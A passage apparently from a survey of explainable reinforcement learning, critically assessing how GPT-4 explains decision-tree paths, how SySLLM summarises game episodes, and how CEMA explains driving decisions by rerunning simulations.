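| Rescue-first, ambiguous | 90% | 60% | 70% | 85% | 80% | 80% |
| Explore-first, distant | 90% | 40% | 20% | 95% | 60% | 65% |
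| Explore-first, near | 100% | 70% | 40% | 80% | 45% | 50% |
| Explore-first, ambiguous | 90% | 0% | 0% | 90% | 5% | 30% |
| Fixed-route | 80% | 5% | 0% | 40% | 65% | 35% |

In ambiguous moments, which are the most informative, GPT-4 without the path tended to describe every agent as rescue-first, which is what a sensible person might do in a disaster. It therefore looked fairly accurate when the agent was rescue-first, but it never identified the strategy of an explore-first agent. With the path, it identified the strategy correctly 90% of the time for both kinds of agent. The paths of explore-first agents mostly test whether rooms have been explored, while those of rescue-first agents mostly test for rubble, so an explore-first agent's path contains direct evidence against GPT-4's default assumption.

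The path was less helpful for identifying the exact room an agent was heading for. With explore-first agents, GPT-4 named the right room for only 25% of distant goals and 70% of near goals. For near goals, it was right 95% of the time when it had sample moves and 90% when it had only the current state. Zhang and colleagues report that the path did best in every category except the distant goals of rescue-first agents, but the near goals of explore-first agents are another exception.

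Given the path, GPT-4 also correctly predicted only 40% of the moves a rescue-first agent would make after reaching a near goal. The path contains the conditions for the current move, and once that move achieves the goal, they are of little use for predicting the next one. *Interpretable Local Tree Surrogate Policies* (2021) proposes a different kind of tree that would help here. Its branches are the sequences of actions the agent may take next, up to a chosen number of steps, with predictions of their outcomes.

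The results for the fixed-route agents show that a model can predict a move correctly and still explain it wrongly. Given sample moves, GPT-4 correctly predicted 65% of the agents' next moves but never gave the right reason for a move. It had detected that the agents moved north and south, and it could rule out north when an agent was already in the top row.

### Hallucination rates by input

Zhang and colleagues also measured how often GPT-4's explanations and predictions contained hallucinations. They counted both false facts and faulty reasoning. With the path as input, the rate for explanations was between 0% and 15%, depending on the behaviour and the kind of moment. The other inputs usually produced far more:

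| Text | Path | Sample moves | State only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation: rescue-first, ambiguous | 5% | 38% | 32% |
| Explanation: explore-first, distant | 15% | 50% | 60% |
| Explanation: explore-first, near | 8% | 38% | 32% |
| Explanation: fixed-route | 5% | 57% | 30% |
| Prediction: rescue-first, ambiguous | 8% | 42% | 30% |
| Prediction: explore-first, near | 20% | 52% | 42% |
| Prediction: fixed-route | 12% | 55% | 28% |

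Giving the model sample moves often led to more hallucinations than giving it no information about the agent's behaviour. GPT-4 made more cautious claims when it had only the current state, so it hallucinated less but also explained less.

The path may not account for all of these large differences. GPT-4 received the path as sentences such as "room (2, 2) contains rubble", while the other two inputs described each room as a row of ones and zeros. The researchers used rows of digits to save space, since a single state written out in full takes about 1,200 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text). The prompt for the path also included a warning that the agent might be choosing badly, which the other two prompts for the rescue task lacked. The digit format and the missing warning both probably made GPT-4 more likely to misread the other inputs or rely on its default assumption.

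A 2025 test with Pac-Man was fairer because all three prompts named the features in words and included the warning. GPT-4o ranked the explanations by how well they matched the true reasons, and those based on the decision path still came first. The same was true of explanations written by three weaker models, GPT-3.5, Llama-2 and Starling.

The result for sample moves is also dated, because only five moves fitted into GPT-4's prompt in the first experiments. Current models accept much longer prompts, and a model given hundreds of an explore-first agent's moves might well detect that the agent walks past victims.

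### What readers preferred and predicted

The researchers ran three studies in which people chose the more helpful of two explanations of the same move. The explanations came from GPT-4, a human expert, and a template that only listed the conditions on the path.

| Study | People | Path or template? | Path or sample moves? | Path or human expert? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, 2023 | 32 | path | – | no preference for the expert |
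| Second, 2023 | 40 | path | path | no preference for the expert |
| Third, 2025 | 29 | path | no significant difference | expert |

The two earlier studies support the claim that GPT-4's explanations are as helpful as an expert's, but the third does not. In all three, people preferred GPT-4's explanations based on the decision path to the template. The path and the template contain the same information, so this is good evidence that GPT-4 adds something by picking out the conditions that matter. In the first study, GPT-4 and the expert tended to mention the same features, while the template listed many rooms that an agent was not in.

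The third study also tested prediction. Participants watched an agent without knowing which behaviour it followed, predicted its next move, read an explanation and predicted again. They did significantly better with path explanations than with the template, explanations based on sample moves or no explanation. The odds of a correct prediction were about 4, 14 and 18 times as high as in the other three conditions, although the paper's main text and appendix differ on which figure belongs to which comparison.

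Participants predicted about as well with GPT-4's explanations as with the expert's, but the evidence for this is weak. The statistical test used only the 16 cases in which one explanation led to a correct prediction and the other did not. The reported p-value of 0.455 corresponds to a split of 10 to 6, and only a split of 13 to 3 or wider would have been significant. The test could easily have missed a moderate difference between GPT-4 and the expert.

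The most striking result is that participants liked explanations based on sample moves about as much as path explanations, even though the sample moves led to much worse predictions. In interviews, some said they had noticed that such an explanation did not fit the agent's strategy, but had accepted it because it could have been true of a different agent. A developer who chose a method by asking users which they preferred would therefore have had no reason to pick path explanations.

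Participants were also bad at spotting hallucinations. The explanations they marked as containing errors were not significantly related to the ones that actually contained them. Hallucinations did not significantly affect their predictions either, perhaps because a wrong detail about a distant room seldom changes the agent's next move. Most participants were university students, so the results may differ for other readers.

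### Follow-up questions

Readers can also ask GPT-4 questions. In the first version of the work, a user asked why the medic had not considered a victim in room (2, 2). GPT-4 replied that the victim was missing from the path, so either the observation had not captured the victim or the medic had not taken the victim into account, which could be a flaw in the medic's decision-making. The second possibility is close to the truth for an explore-first medic, but such a medic is following its rule, which is to ignore victims until it has explored every room. GPT-4 had suggested in its first explanation that the medic was prioritising exploration, but did not connect this with the victim.

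The reasoning in that reply is also risky. A condition can be missing from a path because the agent ignores it, or because the tree tested a correlated condition instead. The prompt encourages GPT-4 to favour the interpretation that the agent ignores it.

Zhang and colleagues ran two small studies to test whether such conversations helped. The first collected 20 responses from five people. The second collected 40 responses from ten people, who chatted with GPT-4 for up to five minutes about each move. In both, participants found the chat helpful when the agent was explore-first and mostly unnecessary when it was rescue-first. They too had expected the agent to rescue victims at once, so they had more to ask when it didn't. They mainly asked for clarification, shorter answers, or what would happen if something were different.

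Neither study checked whether GPT-4's answers were true, which matters most for the "what if" questions. If a user asks what the medic would have done had room (3, 4) already been explored, the answer depends on a different branch of the tree, but GPT-4 was given only one path. It has to guess from the task description and its general expectations, which misled it about explore-first agents. The system could run the changed state through the tree and give GPT-4 the new path, or run the agent in the changed situation, as a later system for driving does. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (2026) proposes finding wrong answers by checking a language model's explanations against a model checker, which can calculate the correct answer exactly.

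### When the tree and the agent disagree

All of this depends on how well the tree copies the agent. Over 5,000 episodes, the researchers counted how often the two chose the same action:

| Agent | Explore-first | Rescue-first | Fixed-route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medic | 87.7% | 87.1% | 100% |
| Engineer | 82.9% | 96.4% | 100% |

The figures were lower in the two games they added in 2025, at 77.9% for Pac-Man and 75.0% for BabyAI, a grid game in which the agent has to find a red ball. The researchers attribute some of the mismatches in the rescue task to the tree's lack of memory. The tree uses only the current state, and two states can look alike even when the agent is in the middle of different plans.

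When the tree and the agent choose different actions, the system gives no explanation. This is a sensible safeguard, but it leaves about one in six of the explore-first engineer's moves and a quarter of the moves in BabyAI unexplained. Users are likely to want an explanation most when an agent does something unusual, and those may be the moves that a simple tree gets wrong. The accuracy figures also cover only the moves where the tree and the agent agreed.

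The safeguard doesn't catch a tree that matches the agent's actions but bases them on different features. Suppose someone trains a tree on ordinary runs of the T-maze agent that follows the floor instead of the pill. A tree that tests only the pill's position would copy that agent almost perfectly. GPT-4 would then write that the agent went left because the pill was on the left, which describes the tree's decision correctly but not the agent's. DAgger would not help, because the floor and the pill's position are still correlated when the tree chooses the actions.

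Zhang and colleagues accept that an explanation is not guaranteed to match the agent's actual decision process. They argue that it only has to be faithful enough to be useful, like the rough ideas people have about why their pets do things. That is reasonable for someone who works alongside an agent in familiar conditions, but much less so for someone who wants to know what the agent will do when conditions change, because the floor and the pill then no longer go together.

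### From single moves to the whole agent

A tree that predicts most single moves correctly can still predict a whole episode badly. If the explore-first engineer's tree matches 83% of moves and its errors are independent, it matches ten moves in a row only 0.83¹⁰ ≈ 16% of the time. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) copied trained game-playing agents with decision trees and other simple models, and had a language model put the results into words. For one lunar lander agent, the tree chose the same action in 78.0% of states but earned only 45.6% of the agent's total reward. A logistic regression model chose the same action in 73.0% of states but earned 198.4% of the agent's reward, so neither model behaved much like the agent over a whole landing.

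Explanations of single moves can also be correct without revealing the agent's rule. The researchers list the engineer that moved east towards the rubble as an example of explore-first behaviour, although the explanation describes it as looking mainly for rubble. Both can be true, because an explore-first engineer goes back for the rubble once it has seen every room. But someone who read only that explanation would take it for a rescue-first agent, and someone who read only one from earlier in the episode might think it ignores rubble. Neither explanation gives the order of the two phases, which the rule depends on.

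A reader could work out the order from a series of explanations that covered both phases and the change between them, but the reader would then have to do the summarising. Admoni and colleagues raise the same objection to showing people selected clips. One good explanation is nearly enough for the fixed-route agent, since it behaves the same way throughout. Most trained agents probably fall somewhere in between.

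Alternatively, the language model can be given the whole tree, which covers every state the agent might meet, as Qian and colleagues did with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. This works best when the tree is small and readers can understand its conditions, as in lunar lander, where they concern speed, angle and contact with the ground. In Ms. Pac-Man, the agent sees only images, so a neural network first reduces each image to 16 numbers. One path through the tree has three conditions: feature 13 is above 0.81, feature 7 is at most 1.97 and feature 11 is at most 20.08. The path is much shorter than the engineer's, but the features have no names, so a language model can only repeat the numbers or guess what they stand for.

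## Summarising many game episodes with a language model

A language model can also read an agent's log directly, without a decision tree in between. SySLLM, which Admoni and colleagues presented in 2026, turns dozens of logged episodes into text and has a language model write a single account of the agent's habits. This avoids the errors that arise when a tree copies the agent badly. But a tree shows which features its own choices depend on. Without one, the language model has to find both the patterns and the reasons for them in the log.

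The researchers tried this on nine agents. Seven played games from MiniGrid, a collection of small puzzles on a grid. Three of the seven were the Unlock agents from earlier, which have to fetch a key and open a locked door. These were the "goal-directed" agent with the wide view, the "short-sighted" agent with the three-by-three view, and the random agent. The other two, one trained and one random, played Crafter, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and fights zombies.

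### Turning steps into text

SySLLM uses two captioners built from hand-written rules. One lists the objects in the agent's view and how many squares away they are, and the other turns each action into a phrase such as "move forward". In Crafter, the captions also cover the agent's inventory, health, nearby threats and achievements, and include a text map of the visible squares. For each step, the system stores the two captions, the reward so far and the episode number.

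The stored text covers 50 episodes for each MiniGrid agent and five for each Crafter agent. At the average episode lengths the researchers measured, that comes to about 1,000 steps for the goal-directed agent, 2,200 for the short-sighted one, 3,500 for the random one and 1,200 for the trained Crafter agent.

The published algorithm seems to leave out a line. It saves the running reward before each action takes effect, so the log would never contain the reward for opening the door, which comes with the last action. The prompt mentions a final entry with a blank action, so the actual program presumably adds that entry.

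Captions fix fewer distinctions in advance than predicates do. In Hayes and Shah's system, an answer can draw only the distinctions that a person has written predicates for. A language model given a caption such as "a key three squares to the left" can treat the distance, the direction or the key as important.

### What the prompt contains

The summaries come from OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which receives a prompt with four parts:

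- General instructions, with a list of topics to cover, such as recurring patterns, handling of obstacles, differences between episodes and the agent's field of vision
- A description of the game, including its goal, the possible actions and the limit of 70 steps per episode
- The captioned episodes
- Instructions for the output, which should be concise, include numbers, avoid trivial statements and suit readers without technical knowledge

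The researchers arrived at this prompt by trial and error. They first asked only for a description of the agent's behaviour, but the summaries were too generic. They then added the list of topics, divided the prompt into sections and asked for numbers, reading the new summaries after each change.

The description of the game helps the model make sense of the captions, but it also contains part of the answer. The full summary of the goal-directed agent begins by stating that the agent's primary goal is to find a key and use it to open a door, which GPT-4 Turbo could have written from the description without reading any episodes.

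The list of topics has a similar effect, because the model tends to write something about each one. For field of vision, the prompt adds a reminder that the agent may see only part of the grid. GPT-4 Turbo then wrote that the goal-directed agent's field of vision heavily influenced its decisions, inferred "a limited perception range" and suggested widening it. It made almost the same point about the short-sighted agent. The researchers had given the two agents different fields of vision, so the summaries should have differed clearly on this topic. The log contained evidence of the difference, because only the goal-directed agent's captions can mention objects several squares away.

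The same summary refers to 70 episodes, although the log contained 50. The prompt gives 70 as the maximum number of steps, so the model may have used the step limit as the number of episodes.

### When the log is too long

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once. If the log exceeds this limit, SySLLM splits it into pieces that fit, summarises each piece and then summarises the combined summaries, repeating the process if they are still too long. In Crafter, GPT-4 Turbo wrote one summary for each of the five episodes and then merged them.

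The merging step can lose patterns because it works only from the summaries. For example, an agent might put down a stone wall exactly once in each of five episodes, just before it rests. Within one episode, the wall looks like a minor detail, so all five summaries might leave it out, and the merging step could not recover it. A model given all five episodes together could detect the pattern.

Merging prose summaries also makes numbers less reliable. The merging prompt for Crafter instructs the model to calculate how much the agent's mix of actions varied between episodes. This requires counts of each action, which a prose summary is unlikely to include in full. The final summary of the trained agent still contains the phrase "low variance across episodes". A few lines of code could have calculated the variation from the log.

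### Choosing one summary out of ten

A language model writes a different text each time it runs, so SySLLM generates ten candidate summaries and keeps one. A second model, an embedding model, turns each candidate Tᵢ into a list of numbers φ(Tᵢ), so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The system then calculates the average of the lists, called the centroid, and each candidate's distance from it:

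c = (1/K) Σ φ(Tᵢ) and dᵢ = ‖φ(Tᵢ) − c‖, where K is the number of candidates.

It ranks the candidates by distance and keeps the one whose rank is closest to K/2, which is the fifth of ten. Here is an example with invented distances:

| Rank | Candidate | Distance from the centroid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | 0.18 |
| 2 | A | 0.21 |
| 3 | H | 0.23 |
| 4 | F | 0.25 |
| **5** | **J** | **0.27** |
| 6 | D | 0.29 |
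| 7 | I | 0.31 |
| 8 | B | 0.34 |
| 9 | G | 0.38 |
| 10 | E | 0.41 |

SySLLM would keep candidate J. Candidates near the centroid make more general statements, Admoni and colleagues found, while those further away include more details of particular situations. The fifth is a compromise between the two.

They describe the result as a consensus, but the system keeps candidate J whole and discards the other nine, so a false claim that appears only in J stays in. Distance from the centroid also has no direct connection with truth. If GPT-4 Turbo summarised the agent that fetches the key even when the door is open, nine candidates might state that it fetches the key when it needs to, and only one might mention that it also does so when the door is open. The accurate candidate would probably be far from the centroid, and the system would drop it.

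A true consensus method would split all ten candidates into separate claims and keep the claims that appear in most of them. This would remove one-off errors, but not errors that the prompt or the captions cause in every candidate.

The selection also multiplies the amount of text the model has to write. In the published algorithm, it happens at every level of the recursion, so the model writes ten candidates for each of five Crafter episodes and ten more for the merged summary, or 60 texts in all.

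### Checking the claims against the numbers

Admoni and colleagues support the summaries by setting some of their claims beside measured results. These results allow a closer check than the paper makes. The Farama Foundation's *Unlock* page, part of MiniGrid's documentation, gives the reward for opening the door as

1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / maximum steps),

and a failed episode earns nothing. If the goal-directed agent's failures ran to the limit of 70 steps, the average length L of its successful episodes follows from its success rate and its overall average of 20.25 steps:

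0.93 L + 0.07 × 70 = 20.25,

which gives L ≈ 16.5. The reward for a success of that length is about 0.79. Multiplied by 0.93, this gives 0.73, exactly the average reward in the paper. The same calculation for the short-sighted agent gives about 37 steps per success and an average reward of 0.41, which also matches.

| Agent | Claim in the summary | Measured or calculated result |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed | "averaging 15–25 steps" | About 16.5 steps per success |
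| Goal-directed | "near-maximal cumulative rewards" | About 0.79 per success and 0.73 overall, out of 1 |
| Short-sighted | "identifies keys and doors efficiently" | 77% success, about 37 steps per success |
| Short-sighted | "follows a right-wall method" | No published measurement |
| Random | "exhibits unstructured behavior" | No successes, average length 70 steps |

The claim about the goal-directed agent's steps is accurate. "Near-maximal" is generous for its reward, though no agent could earn the full 1, because walking to the key and the door takes time. Both agents are described as efficient, which would mislead a reader choosing between them. The short-sighted agent fails in almost a quarter of its episodes, and when it succeeds it takes more than twice as long as the goal-directed agent.

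The full summary of the goal-directed agent also omits failures, and in it GPT-4 Turbo wrote that there was no evidence of the agent getting stuck. An agent with a 7% failure rate has about a 3% chance of completing 50 episodes without failing (0.93⁵⁰ ≈ 0.03). The log therefore almost certainly included some episodes in which the agent ran out of time, and these would matter most to someone deciding whether to rely on the agent.

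The random agent's success rate and episode length fit the claim but hardly support it, because an agent that turned in circles for 70 steps would have the same results, and its behaviour would be highly structured. The claim is true because the researchers built the agent to act at random. They could have tested it from the log by counting how often the agent took each action.

Crafter gives similar cases. In the paper, the trained agent's "survival-oriented strategy" appears alongside its reward and its average of 11.33 achievements. Episode length measures survival more directly, and the trained agent lasted 235 steps on average, only 43% longer than the random agent's 164.

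GPT-4 Turbo's summary of the random Crafter agent contains two claims that conflict with how the agent works. The first is that the agent frequently chooses to do nothing. The game has 17 actions, so an agent that picks among them evenly does nothing about 6% of the time, as often as it takes any other action. The second, under the heading "Predictable Behavior", is that the agent's patterns of action are consistent. Its results are predictably poor, but nobody could predict its next move because it picks each one at random. The summary also attributes the agent's failed attempts at crafting to a lack of understanding, although a random agent isn't trying to craft anything.

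### A jump that the game does not allow

In Lava Gap, another MiniGrid game, the agent has to cross a room divided by a strip of lava. Admoni and colleagues list the central claim of this agent's summary as "Jumps gap consistently" and support it with a success rate of 100% and an average length of 10.82 steps.

The agent in *Lava Gap* cannot jump. The Farama Foundation's page for the game lists turning left, turning right and moving forward as the only useful actions. The gap is the safe opening in the lava, so the agent walks through it. A summary that says the agent jumps over the gap is therefore wrong, but the success rate could not reveal this mistake because it only measures whether the agent reached the other side.

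GPT-4 Turbo may not have made this mistake. A longer extract from the same summary describes the agent as avoiding lava and turning away from obstacles, but doesn't mention jumping. A researcher may have added the jump when shortening the claim. If so, people can introduce errors into a summary as easily as language models can, and the supporting figures will look just as convincing.

The documentation for Unlock mistakenly marks picking up objects as unused, although the agent needs to pick up the key. Someone who relied on that label would wrongly reject the claim in the random agent's summary that the agent picks up keys and drops them again. The evidence against the jump is stronger because the action lists for the two games don't include jumping.

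### How experts scored the summaries

Admoni and colleagues also compared the language model's summaries with those of six graduate students who work on reinforcement learning. For each agent, three of the students watched a video of about 120 seconds and wrote their own summary, following much the same instructions as the model. The researchers then broke all the summaries into separate points and compared them by hand, scoring a full match as 1, a partial match as 0.5 and no match as 0.

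Recall measures how much of what the experts wrote also appears in the generated summary. For one expert, it is the average score of the expert's points. If the summary fully matches two of an expert's four points, partly matches one and misses one, recall is (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0)/4 = 0.625.

Precision measures how much of the generated summary the experts accept. The experts marked each point in the summary that they had not made themselves as matched, partly matched or not matched. If an expert accepts ten of a summary's 13 points, partly accepts two and rejects one, precision is 11/13 ≈ 0.85, since a partly accepted point counts as half.

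| Agent | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Unlock, goal-directed | 0.687 | 0.864 |
| Unlock, short-sighted | 0.878 | 0.839 |
| Dynamic Obstacles | 0.739 | 0.769 |
| Lava Gap | 0.794 | 0.811 |
| Red-Blue Doors | 0.871 | 0.834 |
| Crossing | 0.914 | 0.795 |
| Crafter, trained | 0.931 | 0.871 |
| Crafter, random | 0.902 | 0.929 |
| Mean | 0.840 | 0.839 |

Recall ranges from 0.687 to 0.931 and precision from 0.769 to 0.929. The ranges in the paper's text are narrower because they omit Crafter. The researchers conclude that both measures were "consistently above 0.8". The means were above 0.8, but recall was below 0.8 for three agents and precision was below 0.8 for two.

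Three of the published averages differ slightly from those calculated from the individual experts' scores, which give a recall of 0.889 for Crossing, and a precision of 0.859 for the short-sighted agent and 0.911 for the random Crafter agent. Correcting them would barely change the overall means. The paper's formula for precision gives each point the highest score from any expert, but the published figures average the experts' scores, which is stricter.

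The experts differed a good deal. For the goal-directed agent, recall was 0.917 against one expert's summary and only 0.500 against another's. Across all agents, the experts gave identical scores 70% of the time. Gwet's AC1, a measure that corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.72. It is defined as

AC1 = (p_a − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_a is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. This correction can only lower the figure, so the 0.72 cannot come from the same 70%. The likely explanation is that 70% is the share of points on which all three experts agreed, while AC1 compares experts in pairs. If two of the three agreed on each remaining point, one pair in three would match there, which brings agreement between pairs to 80%. An AC1 of 0.72 then implies a chance agreement of about 29%, which is believable.

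Substantial agreement of this kind means that experts read the same videos and claims in similar ways. They could still be wrong together.

### What two minutes of video can confirm

Some claims are easy to check in a short video. A viewer can see whether the agent turns towards the key, whether it touches lava and which door it opens first. Other claims need more than that:

- A claim about average steps requires counting, over many episodes.
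- A claim that behaviour is consistent requires enough episodes to show exceptions. If a video showed ten episodes of the goal-directed agent, there would be a 48% chance that it contained no failure.
- A claim about how often an agent takes an action requires a tally, such as the one that would have shown that the random Crafter agent does nothing only about 6% of the time.
- A claim about what drives a choice requires a rerun with something changed.

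For claims of the last three kinds, an expert can say little more than that they seem right. The random Crafter agent's summary received the highest precision score, even though it includes the claims about doing nothing and about predictable behaviour. The experts may have marked those two claims down, but with a score that high, they probably had few serious objections. For this agent, precision was closer to a measure of plausibility than of faithfulness.

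Admoni and colleagues quote only one hallucination, a claim that the Crossing agent "frequently checks for walls in its path and adjacent tiles". All the experts rejected it. The claim was easy to doubt because the agent has no separate action for looking, so checking would not show up in a video. The researchers consider hallucinations rare, but the summaries' mean precision was 0.839, about a sixth short of a perfect score. Some of that shortfall will be due to true claims that the experts could not confirm from the video.

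Shared expectations also raise the scores. The experts and GPT-4 Turbo had the same list of topics and description of the game, and they would probably make similar assumptions about an agent in a room with a key. If they were shown the T-maze agent that follows the floor, they would all describe it as going for the pill. Recall and precision would be high even though the summary would be wrong about what drives the agent.

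Checking the text against the log would avoid this dependence on opinion, at least for claims about what the agent does. Terra and colleagues did this by turning their sentences back into rules. Most of SySLLM's sentences, such as "adjusts its path accordingly", are too vague to turn into rules. But someone could test the claim about the short-sighted agent's right-wall method by finding every step at which it faced a wall and counting how often it turned right.

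### Preferred to video, but no better for recognising the agent

The researchers compared SySLLM's summaries with clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, which selects important and varied moments. They recruited 200 people through Prolific, a website for finding study participants, and analysed the answers of 192, excluding those who failed an attention check or finished too quickly. Everyone first read a tutorial on Unlock and passed a quiz on its rules.

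In the first task, participants watched a 120-second video of either the goal-directed or the short-sighted agent. They then saw a written summary and a set of clips, in varying order, and rated each on eight scales from 1 to 7. The written summary scored higher on all eight, and 75.5% of participants (145 people) judged it better.

In the second task, each participant received only one of the two formats. For each of the three Unlock agents, they saw a summary and chose which of three 20-second videos showed that agent. Participants did better than guessing with both formats, and accuracy did not differ significantly between the formats for any agent. Those who read text were significantly more confident about the short-sighted agent, but not about the other two.

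The study found no significant difference between the formats, but it could have missed a moderate one in either direction. With about 96 people in each group, if 70% of one group answered correctly, a difference between the groups would have had to be about 13 percentage points to be statistically significant. The odds ratios were 0.58, 0.76 and 1.39, so the small differences did not all favour the same format. The study therefore does not support the paper's suggestion that text might do better at this task.

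The first task also somewhat favoured text. Participants had just watched two minutes of the agent, so the text gave them something new, while the clips were more footage of the same kind. This put clips at a disadvantage on two of the eight scales, which measured whether the summary provided insights not apparent from the video and whether people preferred it to just watching the video.

Even so, participants strongly preferred the text. Several said that it interpreted the agent's behaviour for them, whereas they had to interpret the clips themselves. One wrote that the agent seemed to turn at random corners and that "The summary explains why." Another said the text helped them identify "strategies and code that the agent is using", such as always turning right at a wall. That participant was mistaken about how the agent works, because it is a neural network and contains no such code. GPT-4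 Turbo had inferred the rule from the log, and nobody had tested whether the agent follows it.

This helps to explain how people can prefer the text without recognising the agent any better. A written interpretation saves readers effort and makes them feel they understand the agent, whether or not it is right. To recognise an agent, they need statements that are true of it and false of the others. The summaries of both trained Unlock agents describe finding keys and using them well, which helps readers rule out the random agent but not tell the trained ones apart. The right-wall claim is more distinctive, and may be why readers felt more confident about the short-sighted agent. It gave them something definite to look for in the videos, but they did not choose the correct one significantly more often.

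A simple control would have shown how much the preference depends on accuracy. Some participants could have watched the short-sighted agent and then received the goal-directed agent's summary. If they had liked it just as much, the ratings would clearly not measure faithfulness.

Readers do not always prefer the format that helps them more. Participants answered more questions correctly with the 2025 team summaries by Boggess and colleagues than with side-by-side graphs, but their ratings showed only a limited preference for the summaries. The researchers suggest that the graphs' flowchart layout was more familiar. Terra and colleagues cite earlier research in which people preferred text to graphics regardless of expertise, and other research in which text led people to rely too heavily on AI. People would therefore probably prefer text even if SySLLM's summaries were only moderately accurate.

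### The captioners and the age of the model

Hand-written captioners are practical in a simulator because a program can read the position of every object directly. They are harder to justify for agents that receive images. The trained Crafter agent receives a 64 by 64 pixel image, while the captions list its inventory, its health and the objects around it. If the agent reacts to something in the image that the captions leave out, such as darkness, GPT-4 Turbo will have to attribute the behaviour to something else.

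Outside a simulator, a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) could write the captions. Admoni and colleagues propose this for more complex settings, but the captioner would be a second source of hallucinations. If it made a mistake in 2% of steps, a log of 1,000 steps would contain about 20 false statements, and the summarising model would have no way to identify them. Random mistakes would mostly disappear in a summary of general habits, but a systematic mistake, such as calling every closed door locked, would look like a pattern.

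GPT-4 Turbo dates from 2023, so the results are weak evidence of how well current models would do. A newer model could probably read all five Crafter episodes at once, which would make the merging step unnecessary. It could also write and run code to count steps, failures and turns before describing them. That should prevent mistakes such as the reference to 70 episodes, and would make the model less likely to overlook the failures in the log.

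A newer model would not fix the problems that come from the input, because it would still have no evidence about anything the captions omit and no way to separate two causes that always occur together in the log. Its text might also be more persuasive. In *Faithful Language-Based Explanations for Decision-Making Agents*, Admoni (2026) concludes from SySLLM that the faithfulness of explanations becomes harder to assess as they become more abstract and fluent. The same concern applies to language models that explain their own answers. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, by Admoni, Amir and colleagues, examines this by comparing the features behind an answer with those behind its explanation.

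## Explaining driving decisions by rerunning the simulation

SySLLM looks for habits across many episodes, but people also ask about single events. A passenger whose self-driving car suddenly moves into the left lane wants to know why it did so at that moment, and the log contains only one example of the move. Two of the systems below try to explain a scenario in which the car (vehicle 0) is approaching a T-junction in the right lane. Vehicle 1 cuts in from the left lane and brakes, and vehicle 0 then moves left. In one version, vehicle 2 is also waiting at the junction.

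The log records these events in order but does not show which of them mattered. Vehicle 0 may have changed lanes because vehicle 1 was slowing down, because vehicle 2 might pull out, because the left lane had just become free, or because it was going to anyway. More logs would help only if these events sometimes happened separately, which the floor and the pill in the T-maze never did. In a simulator, a researcher can separate them by removing vehicle 1, running the same few seconds again and checking whether vehicle 0 still changes lanes.

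### Which cause to mention

Reruns usually turn up more causes than people want in an explanation. For example, people say lightning caused a forest fire, even though the fire also needed oxygen. Quillien and Lucas (2023), in *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection*, explain this choice with what later work calls the counterfactual effect size model. In this model, people imagine alternatives that are likely in general and similar to what happened, and they pick the factor most strongly correlated with the outcome across those alternatives.

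Suppose a drunk driver crashes into a tree. If we imagine the same drive many times, with the same road and weather, the car crashes every time the driver is drunk and never when the driver is sober. Removing the tree wouldn't prevent the crash, because a drunk driver would hit something else. People therefore blame the drinking, although the tree was just as much a part of the actual crash.

For a possible cause C and an outcome E, the correlation is

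r = [P(C and E) − P(C) P(E)] / √[P(C)(1 − P(C)) P(E)(1 − P(E))].

In this example, r is 1 for drunkenness and 0 for the tree. Quillien and Lucas use a game with less extreme values. A player draws a ball from each of two boxes and wins only if both balls are coloured. One box has one green ball out of ten, and the other has four blue balls out of ten. If the imagined games follow those odds, the correlation with winning is 0.61 for the green ball and 0.25 for the blue one, so a winner should credit the green ball. In the full theory, the imagined games also stay close to the one that was played, which changes these correlations.

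Quillien and Lucas found that their model fitted people's judgments better than its rivals in four new experiments, although older data could not distinguish between the models. Gerstenberg, in *A counterfactual simulation model of causal judgment*, reports that people judged two identical sequences of events very differently when what would otherwise have happened differed. The details are not settled, and *Assessing alternative models of counterfactual reasoning* (2026) describes a new model that matched the leading ones in a more realistic test.

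The theory describes which causes people find natural to mention, so a system that follows it may produce plausible explanations. Those explanations are also faithful only if the reruns use the agent's actual policy and realistic behaviour for everyone else.

### A hundred alternative futures

CEMA, which Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2023) present in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, turns this theory into a program. The vehicle it explains uses a planner called IGP2. The planner predicts where the other vehicles are heading, then searches for the manoeuvres that should bring the most reward, based on travel time, smoothness and avoiding collisions. CEMA explains an action in four steps:

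1. It rolls the simulation back to a moment before the action.
2. It simulates 100 possible continuations, in which the other vehicles behave in ways the planner considers possible.
3. It records whether the vehicle took the action in each one, what rewards it received and what the other vehicles did.
4. It compares the continuations that contain the action with those that don't.

The comparison gives two kinds of cause, which correspond to Sakai and Nagai's "what for?" and "how come?". To find an action's purpose, CEMA averages each reward component over the continuations with the action and subtracts the average over those without it. Suppose the vehicle changes lanes in 60 continuations and arrives in 12 seconds on average, while it averages 15 seconds in the other 40, and no continuation contains a collision. Changing lanes saves 3 seconds on average and makes no difference to collisions,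 so its purpose is to arrive sooner.

To find the other kind of cause, CEMA trains a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to predict the action from yes-or-no features of the traffic, such as "vehicle 1 is slowing down". It treats the features with the largest weights as the causes. CEMA does this separately for the time before the action and the time after it starts, because the same behaviour can matter at one point and not at another. A conventional sentence generator then produces the text. When asked why the vehicle will change lanes, CEMA answers, "It will decrease the time to goal." Its answers to follow-up questions add that vehicle 1 will be slower because it is going to brake and turn right.

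The planner may give an unusual manoeuvre a probability of almost zero, in which case 100 continuations might never include it. CEMA therefore adjusts each of the d probabilities θᵢ to

φᵢ = (θᵢ + α) / (1 + dα), with α = 0.1.

Probabilities of 0.98, 0.02 and 0 for three routes would become 0.83, 0.09 and 0.08. This makes the continuations more varied, but it also makes odd driving more common than it really is.

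Gyevnar and colleagues compare their calculation of purpose to a randomised trial, but the vehicle changes lanes in response to traffic, not at random, so continuations with a lane change may also contain more slow vehicles. The average could then make a sensible lane change appear to waste time. Because vehicle 1 has already cut in by the moment before the action, rolling back only that far reduces this problem but does not remove it. The regression also cannot separate the effects of two things that always happen together, as vehicle 1's braking and right turn might.

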